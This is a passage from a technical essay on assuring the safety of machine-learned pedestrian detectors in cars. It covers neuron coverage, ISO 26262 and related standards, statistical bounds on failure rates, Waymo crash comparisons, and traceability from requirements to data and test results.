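Part 6 uses coverage to judge whether the tests are complete and to find unintended functions. If the radar software contains a routine that suppresses alerts below 10 km/h and no test runs it, the coverage report will show that the routine was never run. A neural network runs the same code whatever the image shows, so its coverage report looks perfect after a few images.

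*DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, which counts neurons instead of lines of code:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input / all neurons

With the threshold t at 0.75, the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three different networks. Unlike code coverage, these figures leave testers room for improvement. Later variants divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach, or count outputs outside the range seen in training. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki thought that such measures could serve the purpose that code coverage serves in the standard.

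The evidence since then has been mostly negative. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) gives three reasons why the comparison with code breaks down:

- Activating a neuron doesn't fully exercise the logic that is implicit in the network, in the way that running a line of code exercises the line.
- Testers of ordinary software assume that similar inputs behave alike. Adversarial images, which somebody has altered slightly to fool the network, violate this assumption.
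- A more varied set of inputs doesn't necessarily cover more neurons.

The same paper cites studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of errors a set of natural images reveals, but did find one when the set contained adversarial images. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with robustness in 100 networks and found little correlation.

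Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) re-examined earlier work on tests that maximise neuron coverage in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They confirmed that these tests are less effective than gradient-based methods, which calculate the changes to an image that will most increase the network's error. But they also found that retraining with gradient-based methods can't repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests uncovered.

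Much of this research used small pictures of digits and objects. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tested the idea on a detector for people in crowds. They trained the detector on about 10,000 images from CrowdHuman and kept another 5,000 for finding bugs. They altered these 5,000 images in ordinary ways, such as changing the brightness or shifting the picture by up to two pixels, or with an attack designed to make the detector produce many false boxes. An altered image counted as a bug if the detector's average precision on it was at most 60% of its average precision on the original, or at most 30% in other runs.

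They then retrained the detector with the bugs added to its training data. For some of the retrained detectors, an image counted as a bug only if it also activated more neurons than the original image did. If neuron coverage is a useful guide, this condition should select more valuable images. The table shows the average improvement over the first detector, in percent.

| Kind of alteration used to find bugs | Test images | With the coverage condition | Without it |
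|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 26.29 | 25.93 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 60.25 | 63.46 |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 26.35 | 27.16 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.50 | 67.19 |

The condition made no real difference. The small advantage of the detectors trained without it may be chance, since there were only two of them for each kind of alteration. They may also have had more training data, because a looser definition of a bug lets in more images. Extra data could also explain part of the large overall improvement, because Pavlitskaya and colleagues added the original images along with the altered ones and don't report a detector retrained on the same number of ordinary new images.

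Their measurements on the first detector are perhaps stronger evidence against neuron coverage. With the threshold t at 0.25, unaltered test images covered 64.81% of the detector's neurons and corrupted versions covered 63.66%, but its average precision fell from 43.45% on the unaltered images to 25.32% on the corrupted ones. A tester relying on coverage would have judged the two sets about equally good, although the corrupted set exposed far more errors. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. With t at 0.75, the unaltered images covered only 2.55% of the neurons.

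Neuron coverage has therefore not proved a good substitute for code coverage. It is also poor at finding unintended functions. If a detector has learned to recognise people by the pavement they stand on, ordinary test images will activate the neurons that respond to pavements, so those neurons will count as covered and the coverage measure will not expose the problem.

Salay and Czarnecki also propose requiring a team to analyse why each test passed or failed, because passing for the wrong reason is a form of unintended functionality. They also want every feature the model uses to be causally related to its output. The average brightness of an image, for example, wouldn't be acceptable evidence of a pedestrian, however well it predicted the label in the dataset. Both requirements serve the purpose of coverage better than counting neurons does, but a team can meet them only if it can find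 out how the model reaches its outputs.

### What other safety engineers concluded

Henriksson and colleagues looked only at techniques that matter at ASIL D. They report that the standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 unit techniques at that level, and that seven of the 27 need adapting: semi-formal notations, inspection, semi-formal verification, static code analysis, the back-to-back test and two kinds of coverage. The two experts each gave written answers and then an interview. The interviews lasted 48 and 30 minutes.

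The experts considered current tools sufficient for static code analysis and both kinds of coverage. They are sufficient in the sense that they will run on the network's code. But Henriksson and colleagues also write that full branch coverage is irrelevant for a neural network, and that engineers should instead ask how sensitive the network is to disturbances. A slight change to the input shouldn't produce a large change in the output.

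The study also suggests setting requirements for a network's training and architecture instead of for the finished network, and designing tests that detect when a model is uncertain or outside the range of its training data. Its suggestions are more specific than a list of failed methods, but it drew on only two experts, too few to show what the industry thinks.

Borg and colleagues are more pessimistic about ISO 26262. They conclude from their workshops that it "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and they call source-code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing inapplicable. But by the Waterloo counts, most unit techniques still apply in some form. The two assessments are compatible if the techniques that fail are the most important ones, and Salay and Czarnecki do call verification and testing the "heart and soul" of safety assurance.

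Borg and colleagues recommend dealing with the problem outside the detector, for example with a safety cage. They cite a proposal for a cage that monitors the sensor data and takes over when the car is about to enter a dangerous state. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a safety requirement between redundant parts, so they could develop the complicated function under ordinary quality management and apply the demanding methods only to the cage.

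This works only if the cage is simple enough for those methods. SMIRK's cage is itself mainly a neural network, so it couldn't take over the detector's ASIL in this way. A programmed cage could, but it would have to work without recognising pedestrians.

### How the standards responded

ISO 21448 covers the case in which a detector works as built and still misses someone. According to Salay and Czarnecki, who wrote while ISO was still drafting it, the standard addresses such limitations through hazard analysis, the safety concept, and whole-vehicle tests, including road tests. It has no requirements for software development like those in Part 6 of ISO 26262. It therefore gives a team good reason to look for scenes in which the detector fails, but provides no replacement for code inspection. The 2019 version applied only to driver assistance at SAE levels 1 and 2, where the driver remains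 responsible. ISO published the full standard in 2022.

The second edition of ISO 26262 came out in 2018 and extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles. Radlak and colleagues say that it still doesn't cover machine learning, and that its parent standard, IEC 61508, recommends against using artificial intelligence. ISO has been working on a third edition.

In 2024, a joint committee of ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI across all industries. It distinguishes AI technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods to achieve the desired properties, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A pedestrian detector clearly doesn't belong in the first category. Whether it belongs in the second or third depends on how good the substitutes for the lost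 methods are, which is disputed. As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the car industry's most direct answer. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a roadmap for managing risks specific to AI, such as poor performance in scenarios that the training data don't represent. In their own framework, which follows it, engineers treat data as at least as critical to safety as code, and much of the checking moves to the dataset, which reviewers can read. But they also say that existing standards give high-level guidance, which their framework is meant to turn into measurable requirements. Two companies could follow the same guidance and choose very different limits. A PAS is also provisional, and ISO must eventually turn it into a standard or withdraw it.

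Radlak and colleagues would rather fit machine learning into ISO 26262 than write a separate standard, which could contradict the existing ones. Carmakers already expect their suppliers to follow ISO 26262, and a learned component has to run alongside ordinary software developed under it. Radlak and colleagues assign each machine-learning activity to one of the documents the standard already requires, starting with the definition of the vehicle function. They criticise both the Waterloo researchers and Henriksson and colleagues for starting at the lower level of the software unit.

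They also mention that a team may omit a document ISO 26262 requires if it gives a sufficient argument why the document isn't necessary, which makes the 40% less alarming. Similarly, under Part 6, a team whose coverage is too low may give a rationale instead of adding tests. A detector can therefore still be accepted when a method doesn't apply to it, but the team must explain what it did instead, and the assessor must decide whether that was good enough.

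### Stating methods by their purpose

Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard state the intent and required maturity of a technique instead of its details. For example, the standard bans using a variable name twice because the confusion could hide bugs. It could instead require "accepted clarity increasing techniques" and let the team choose them. This would also help programmers who use functional or logic languages, because the current list of techniques favours languages like C and Java, in which a program is a sequence of instructions.

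Such a change would be less radical than it sounds. Borg and colleagues note that the standard already partly exempts software generated from models, and Radlak and colleagues point out that it names the fault injection test without defining it in detail. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products, goes further by listing the topics a safety case must address without prescribing a technology or a pass mark.

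The proposal works well where a learned component has an equivalent method. Corrupting a distance reading and corrupting a weight both test how the car responds to faulty data, so a rule that stated this purpose would cover both. The proposal works much less well for the coding rules, which are meant to let people understand the software. No accepted technique makes several million weights understandable, so an honest team would have to report that it couldn't comply.

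Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations, which describe a model's actual reasoning, from justifications, which a system has learned to produce by imitating how people would defend an answer. A justification such as "pedestrian, because it has two legs" is easy to understand even if the network responded to the pavement. Salay and Czarnecki accept only explanations as a basis for safety assurance. A rule stated by intent would have to include that restriction, because a less honest team might otherwise offer a justification that only looks clear.

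Rules stated by purpose would also be harder to check than specific coding rules. A tool finds reused variable names in seconds, and any two assessors will get the same result. Salay and Czarnecki propose a rule, stated by purpose, that a team must choose the most interpretable type of model among those able to do the job and justify any other choice. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a more interpretable model would have detected pedestrians well enough.

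Neuron coverage is the best argument for caution. It had the same purpose as code coverage and a similar name, and it produced a percentage that a team could report. A standard that asked only for "accepted measures of test completeness" might well have allowed it in 2018. Stating the purpose therefore makes sense only if the standard also requires the team to show that its method achieves that purpose. One way would be to plant a known defect, for instance by training several detectors on data without wheelchair users, and check whether the method distinguishes them from detectors trained on the full dataset.

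## What test results can show about a performance target

A team that has written a performance target, with its unit, conditions and confidence level, still has to show that the detector meets it. A poor detector may pass a small test by luck, so the test has to be large enough to make that unlikely.

### Clean tests

Suppose a detector fails in a share p of encounters, and that the encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

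(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, a team can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the team can claim a failure rate of at most about 1%. A target of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, and a target of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

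The 95% means that a detector that doesn't meet the target would pass at most one such test in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular detector meets the target, which also depends on what the team knew beforehand.

### Tests with some failures

If the detector fails k times, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

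C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. Statisticians call this the exact binomial limit. For a target of 1 in 1,000, it gives these approximate test sizes:

| Failures in the test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 10,500 | 17,000 |

The team has to choose a column before testing starts. If it plans 3,000 trials but is willing to extend the test to 4,700 after one failure, a detector with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

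The invented detector from the first section missed 70 of 1,000 pedestrians, exactly SMIRK's limit of 7%. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its true miss rate is about 8.5%, so the test doesn't show that it meets the target. To show that, a detector could miss at most 56 of 1,000 pedestrians. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would pass that test about 83% of the time. These figures assume that the labels are correct.

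### Frames of the same person

Frames are cheap to collect, but frames of one person aren't independent. If each person appears in m frames and the errors within a person have correlation ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 100 people with 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5. The 10,000 frames are then worth 10,000 / 50.5, or about 200. If the detector missed nobody, the upper limit on its miss rate would be roughly 1.5%, while a tester who treated the frames as independent would report 0.03%.

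Filming the same 100 people for longer hardly helps. At 1,000 frames each, the total rises to 100,000 frames, but these are still equivalent to only about 200 independent frames. Filming 200 people for 50 frames each keeps the total at 10,000 but nearly doubles the equivalent number of independent frames, to about 390.

SMIRK's final test set had tens of thousands of frames but only three human figures. Even if those three were a random sample of all pedestrians and the detector worked perfectly on each, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of pedestrians it fails on would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. That uncertainty would matter on a real road, though it matters little in a simulator with a short list of figures.

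### A bound for every subgroup

Suppose the target is a failure in at most 1% of encounters, and it must hold separately for every combination of day or night, dry or rain, and hidden or fully visible. For 95% confidence in each claim separately, each of the eight combinations needs 299 encounters without a failure, or about 2,400 in all. For 95% confidence in all eight claims together, a cautious calculation gives 505 per combination, or about 4,000 in all.

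Some of the combinations are much rarer than others in ordinary driving. If 20% of encounters happen at night, 10% happen in rain and 15% involve a partly hidden pedestrian, and these conditions are independent, all three occur together in 0.3% of encounters. The team would have to record about 100,000 encounters to get 299 of that kind.

Good detectors can fail such a test too. A detector that fails in only 0.1% of encounters, ten times better than the target, has a 74% chance of having no failures in one group but a 9% chance of having none in all eight. The team should therefore design the test to allow a few failures per group, which makes it even larger.

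An average can hide poor results in a subgroup, even when the sample is large. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports on a study of robotaxis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had 4% more. The Austin result might be due to chance or a local problem, and we can't tell which from the overall figure.

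### From the test set to the road

The formulas assume that the test data are a random sample of what the detector will meet. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) explain that the data often aren't, because they may be biased or imbalanced and may include hardly any critical scenarios. They note that ISO 21448 requires datasets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting such data.

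Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 12% at night. On a test set with 90% daytime images, it misses 3%. In a northern city in winter, where half the encounters happen in the dark, it misses 7%. The team can calculate the winter figure if it knows both rates and the true mix of day and night, but it can't adjust for snow if it has never tested in snow. Dietterich warns that learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the car mostly meets scenes that the training data cover poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

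Using a test set repeatedly also makes its results less trustworthy. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of exactly 7%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 pedestrians. Each version has about a 4% chance of missing 56 or fewer and appearing to meet the target. If the versions make independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 59%. A version that passed would still miss about 7% of pedestrians in new images. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the effect, but developers also fix the failures they see in the test set, which increases it. SMIRK's developers avoided the problem by having another company run the final test after development had ended.

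Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody can set a limit in advance on how much harm a bad fix may do, and that running the software for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. Retraining a detector is such a fix, so earlier test results are weak evidence about the new version.

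Finally, the rate can shift after release. People start riding new kinds of scooter, cameras age, and the carmaker may extend the operational design domain. *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, an Auto.cz report from 2026, explains that Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and comes from areas with practically no snow. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle construction sites, a problem that millions of miles on city streets had done little to reveal.

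### Failure rates too low to test

Even a perfectly representative test takes too long to measure very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, one copy would run for about 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average, and one failure is far too few for a reliable estimate.

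Testers could remove bugs and extrapolate the improvement to estimate when a program will meet its target. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug removals. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other way is to combine several programs and hope they fail independently. If three versions each failed once in a million inputs, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. A test with no joint failures also proves little. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. A team that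 wants to count a second pedestrian detector toward its performance target has the same problem.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an observer who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for t hours without failure should give it only an even chance of lasting another t hours. None of these results depends on how developers built the software, so they apply equally to a trained network.

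*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula for tests with no failures to autonomous cars. At the time, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven.

| What the test has to show | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
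| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first two rows use 95% confidence. The third also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Lowering that chance to 50% would reduce the required distance from 11 billion miles to 5 billion. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't demonstrate safety before release by test-driving alone.

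Fleets have since grown much larger. Clubic reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them since March. This is almost the distance in the first row, but the miles weren't free of deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car hit and killed the rider. If that death counts as a failure, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. If it doesn't, Waymo needs a rule that excludes it, preferably written before the crash. Clubic adds that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

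The numbers are already large enough to show a reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians. Waymo reports 93% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 86. That implies Waymo had six or seven, where human drivers would have had about 92. If Waymo had seven, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 13, which is still far below 92.

The comparison with human drivers remains uncertain. Waymo calculates the human rate itself and corrects it for injuries that drivers don't report. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The IIHS study broadly supports Waymo's results with a smaller, older sample. Kalra and Paddock's distances are now achievable, but Waymo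 collected its miles in driverless cars on public roads, over several years in which its software presumably changed.

### Testing less and covering more

A team can avoid most of the driving by staging the dangerous situations. In the earlier example with invented figures, a collision with a pedestrian becomes imminent once in 100,000 hours, and the brake is allowed to fail in 1 of 100 such encounters. Showing that the brake meets this target would take about 30 million hours of ordinary driving without a failure. Those hours would contain about 300 encounters, which a team could stage on a test track in a few weeks. But the staged encounters have to resemble real ones, and staging doesn't reduce the driving needed to test for ghost braking, which can happen at any moment of an ordinary drive.

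Sahu and Carlan search for failures instead of sampling at random. They measure how well a dataset covers combinations of conditions, add images to fill the gaps, and keep the new images if they lower the detector's score. The scores fell in their trials with stop signs and railway tracks. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate is for a deliberately difficult dataset. The team needs a separate random sample, or the kind of reweighting that Dietterich describes, to estimate the failure rate on the road.

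Dietterich also proposes checking what a network does between its training examples. For two neighbouring examples x₁ and x₂ and a network f, software looks for the α between 0 and 1 that maximises

| f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

This is the largest gap between the network's output and a straight line joining its outputs at the two examples. Where the gap is large, the team creates an example at that point, labels it and retrains the network. The method has to blend descriptions of scenes, such as the positions and speeds of the people in them, because blending the pixels of two photos would make no sense. Dietterich cautions that the software for finding the gap may not scale.

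A small gap would show that the network is smooth, which makes it more reasonable to extend test results to untested scenes. But a smooth network can still be wrong. If it misses a crouching child in both examples, it can also miss every child in between, and the gap would be zero.

### What prior evidence can save

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that calculations like Kalra and Paddock's ignore what engineers know before road testing starts from design reviews, simulations and earlier products. Strigini (2021) explains that in Bayesian inference, such evidence supports a prior distribution, which describes how probable each failure rate is. Engineers then update this distribution with the road test results. Zhao and colleagues use a conservative version of this method, meant to avoid unjustified optimism.

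A simple calculation in that spirit shows how much this can save. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their brake fails in at most 0.1% of encounters, and the target is 1%. To be cautious, they assume the least favourable case that fits this belief, in which the rate is either exactly 0.1% or just over 1%. After n clean encounters, the odds that the brake meets the target are

(0.9 / 0.1) · (0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ

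For 95% confidence the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 83 clean encounters instead of 299.

This result depends heavily on the 90% prior. If the prior should have been 50%, the same 83 encounters justify only 68% confidence, and reaching 95% takes 326 encounters, more than the calculation without a prior requires. Engineers therefore need evidence for the 90%, and Littlewood and Strigini show how slowly a track record provides it. If a development method has succeeded in all ten projects so far and nobody had an opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate applies only if the new project is similar to the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. The doubt is greater for detectors, because networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently.

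When the target failure rate is very low, the saving still leaves too much testing to be practical. With a target of one failure in a billion hours and a 90% belief that the true rate is ten times lower, the same calculation reduces the failure-free hours needed from 3 billion to about 800 million. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that combining a good track record with a long failure-free test gives no dramatic improvement. To verify a median time to failure of a million hours with a thousand hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe that the median is a million hours before testing starts. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, concede that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice, though they find the method feasible for certain ranges of targets and prior beliefs.

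Safety engineers disagree about how much weight to give such figures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard when they could also measure. A pedestrian detector's target failure rate of 1% of encounters is well within the measurable range, but a limit of one death in 100 million hours for the whole vehicle is outside it, at least before release. An argument that the vehicle meets that limit therefore has to rely partly on the envelope, the brakes and the limits on where the car may drive.

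## What traceability means when behaviour comes from data

A test can show how often a detector fails, but an assessor also wants to know why the software behaves as it does. For ordinary software, traces from the code back to the hazard help explain this. A detector's weights cannot be traced this way, because no single weight has its own requirement.

One could instead trace each weight to the training images that influenced it most. Aravantinos and Diehl note that training software could record these links automatically. They reject the idea because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer who followed a link would learn nothing. They compare the problem with code generators, programs that write code from a design. Engineers also need an argument before they trust generated code, but they can read it.

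Tracing the file of weights as a whole is much easier. A team can record the dataset version, architecture and settings that produced it, and even how the cameras were calibrated, though Aravantinos and Diehl warn that teams easily lose track of the dataset version they used. With such a record, a carmaker that discovers a bad batch of labels can find which cars run a detector trained on it, but the record doesn't justify anything the detector does.

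For the radar function, traces revealed requirements that nobody had implemented and functions that nobody had asked for. They also made engineers give a reason for each part, which an outsider could check. Any replacement for these traces has to be judged by how much of this it can still do.

### From the requirement to the images

If the dataset stands in for low-level requirements, each training image can be linked to a high-level requirement, but a correct link doesn't explain why the dataset needs that particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl take the requirement that a function shall recognise obstacles in an urban context. Every image in the dataset shows a city, so every image traces to that same requirement.

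They therefore insert a domain coverage model between the two. It divides the operating conditions into parts, such as "one-way street" and "roundabout". Each image traces to the part it shows, and each part traces to the requirement. Writing the parts down can also expose misunderstandings, for example about whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban. The labels may need their own coverage model. If the detector has to report where a pedestrian is, the labelled positions should cover the whole range.

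How finely to divide the conditions depends on the dataset. If too many images trace to one part, the part is too broad and the links justify nothing, as with "urban". If too few do, the part is too narrow, and the team will never find images for every part. Aravantinos and Diehl don't define "too many" or "too few". They also allow a team to write or change the model after collecting the data, requiring only that the finished documents agree with one another.

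This rule can hide the gaps that the model should reveal. In the invented dataset specification for an emergency brake, the team needed 400 labels for people crouching or lying at night in dark clothes, partly hidden and 25 to 50 m away, but found only 31. Under the rule, the team could call this part too narrow and merge it with seated people. If there were 420 labels of seated people in the same conditions, the merged part would have 451 and pass, although the dataset would be no better. A team should therefore have to give a safety reason for merging two parts, such as evidence that the detector handles both postures equally well.

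Hawkins and colleagues put more documents between the requirement and the images. In AMLAS, their process for building a safety case, a team turns its requirements for the model into requirements for the data, under four headings:

- **Relevance:** the data match the place of use, for instance in how high the camera is mounted.
- **Completeness:** the data cover the conditions the system will meet.
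- **Accuracy:** the labels and measurements are right.
- **Balance:** the samples are suitably distributed over classes and conditions.

A justification report explains why data like these make it possible to train a model that meets its requirements. A separate log records what the team decided while collecting, processing and adding to the data.

In one example of a good traceability link, a detector has to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. A person takes up many pixels and may be partly hidden, so the limit is unclear until somebody decides which point of the body to measure from. The data requirement tells annotators to record the edge of the person closest to the road. Annotators can follow this rule, and reviewers can see why it exists and object to it.

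Hawkins and colleagues also show how quickly such a breakdown grows. Combining 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion gives 16,856 combinations to check. Teams can leave some combinations without data, but Hawkins and colleagues expect them to explain why those gaps are acceptable. They also say that data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. A reviewer of Aravantinos and Diehl's paper had raised the same objection to the domain coverage model.

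### Links that run both ways

Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a plan for a doctoral dissertation, wants to make the link between operating conditions and data precise enough for software to check. An ODD is an operational design domain. Rabe's process has five steps:

1. Describe the operating conditions in ordinary language.
2. Identify the dimensions that matter, such as road type, weather and other vehicles.
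3. Turn the description into a formal set of scenarios. Each scenario combines a model of how the vehicle moves, models of how others around it move, and an environment. Logical constraints remove impossible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway.
4. Compare an existing dataset with these dimensions.
5. Delete the data that the scenarios don't need and collect what is missing.

A "support function" maps each scenario *s* to the set S(s) of all data points that show it. A team can then check whether every S(s) contains any data, whether each contains enough, and whether the data are spread across the scenarios without bias.

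The links are useful in both directions. An empty S(s) is like a requirement with no code, and probably means somebody forgot to collect the data. An image that belongs to no scenario is like code with no requirement. If it shows a pedestrian in snow, either the image doesn't belong in the dataset or the designers forgot snow when they described the operating conditions.

Deleting unneeded training images is riskier than deleting unneeded code. A routine that no requirement calls for can usually be removed without affecting the others, but an image of a pedestrian in snow may have helped the detector recognise pedestrians in general. Rabe's summary says that the process allows a much smaller dataset while preserving performance, but the experiments to test this on the driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes are still planned.

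### From one version to the next

Links to the data leave out the architecture and the learning configuration, which also affect what the detector does. Aravantinos and Diehl observe that engineers choose both by trial and error, changing and retesting the network until the results stop improving. Since nobody can understand the finished network by inspecting it, Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the engineers' decisions instead. The engineers link each new version to the previous one and to that version's score, and they have to justify the change.

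The score has to come from a single measure that suits the function. For example, the measure might allow a car to be mistaken for a pedestrian but not a pedestrian for a car. If the team changes the measure halfway through the project, it has to check the whole chain again.

Here is an invented chain for a detector, with recall measured on 1,000 validation pedestrians:

| New version | Change | Reason given | Recall before | Recall after |
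|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Extra layer for small objects | Version 1 missed distant people | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 | Higher image resolution | Version 2 still missed people beyond 60 m | 90.4% | 92.8% |
| 4 | New random seed | None | 92.8% | 93.1% |

A reviewer can question the changes behind versions 2 and 3, for instance by asking whether the gains came from distant people. Version 4 has a link and a better score, but no stated reason for the change that a reviewer could assess. It found only three more pedestrians than version 3, which could easily be luck.

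Aravantinos and Diehl explain that a developer could cheat by delivering only the final network and claiming that it was the first attempt and happened to work. An assessor could prevent this by requiring every chain to start from a catalogue of approved simple networks, but the developer could then link the final network directly to a simple one and omit the steps in between. Limiting each step to, say, one added layer would prevent that, but some networks improve only after several layers are added, and the smaller versions are all equally bad. Aravantinos and Diehl leave this problem unsolved. An honest chain may also reveal a supplier's trade secrets to the carmaker.

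The version links have much the same weakness as the domain coverage model, although the reviewer who objected to that model called the links an excellent combination of design and testing traceability. An improvement from 88% to 93% shows that the last version is better than the first, but it doesn't show that 93% is enough. A single score can also improve while something important gets worse. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, greatly reduced false positives but made the system miss the road worker far more often.

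Aravantinos and Diehl also assume a fixed dataset. Most teams keep adding images, but the proposal doesn't cover how a team should justify each addition.

### From a wrong answer back to the training images

A team can also start from a mistake. If the detector misses a distant pedestrian, the engineers will want to know which training images are responsible. The influence of a training image z on the answer for a new image x has an exact definition:

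influence = L(x) after training without z − L(x) after training with z

L is the loss. A positive value means that z helped, because the detector does worse on x without it, and a negative value means that z did harm. With 100,000 training images, measuring this directly would take 100,000 extra training runs. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate it from a single trained network:

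influence ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training images, and each ∇L lists how the loss on one image changes with each weight. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how the weights would readjust if z were removed. For a network with 7.5 million weights, like SMIRK's, H has about 56 trillion entries, so software has to approximate it as well.

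The formula holds for small changes around a minimum of the loss. Training of a deep network often stops before it reaches a minimum, and the loss may be so flat in some directions that H has no usable inverse. Even exact retraining would not clearly show the effect of a single image. If the detector's output changes after retraining without z, the random seed may be the cause, as with the copies of ResNet-50, and the team would have to average over many runs to find out.

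Near-duplicates, such as 100 successive frames of one person, also make it hard to trace an answer to individual images. Removing one frame barely changes the answer because the other 99 contain nearly the same information, although together the frames may determine it. It makes more sense to attribute an answer to a whole scene or person than to a single frame.

For a deep network, a training image's influence score is a clue that engineers have to check. They can remove the 500 images with the highest scores, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results with those from removing 500 random images. If the results are similar, the scores are useless for that detector.

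Such clues can still be useful. Suppose the images that most lowered the distant pedestrian's score all contain small, unlabelled figures. The engineers would probably find the annotation rule to skip anyone less than 25 pixels tall, and they could change it. But if the detector misses wheelchair users because the dataset has none, the method can't identify the cause, because it only ranks images that are in the dataset.

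### From the requirement to the test result

A team can still trace a safety requirement to a test result, regardless of how the detector learned its behaviour. The team derives a measurable limit from the requirement, tests the detector and records the result next to the limit. The main task is justifying the limit. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, apply this approach to a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. A learned component finds the lane markings in camera images, and ordinary software uses them to estimate the car's position and steer.

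The car in their example is 1.8 m wide and drives at 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 m wide. The requirements go down in four levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Never misjudge the sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; never extrapolate old markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
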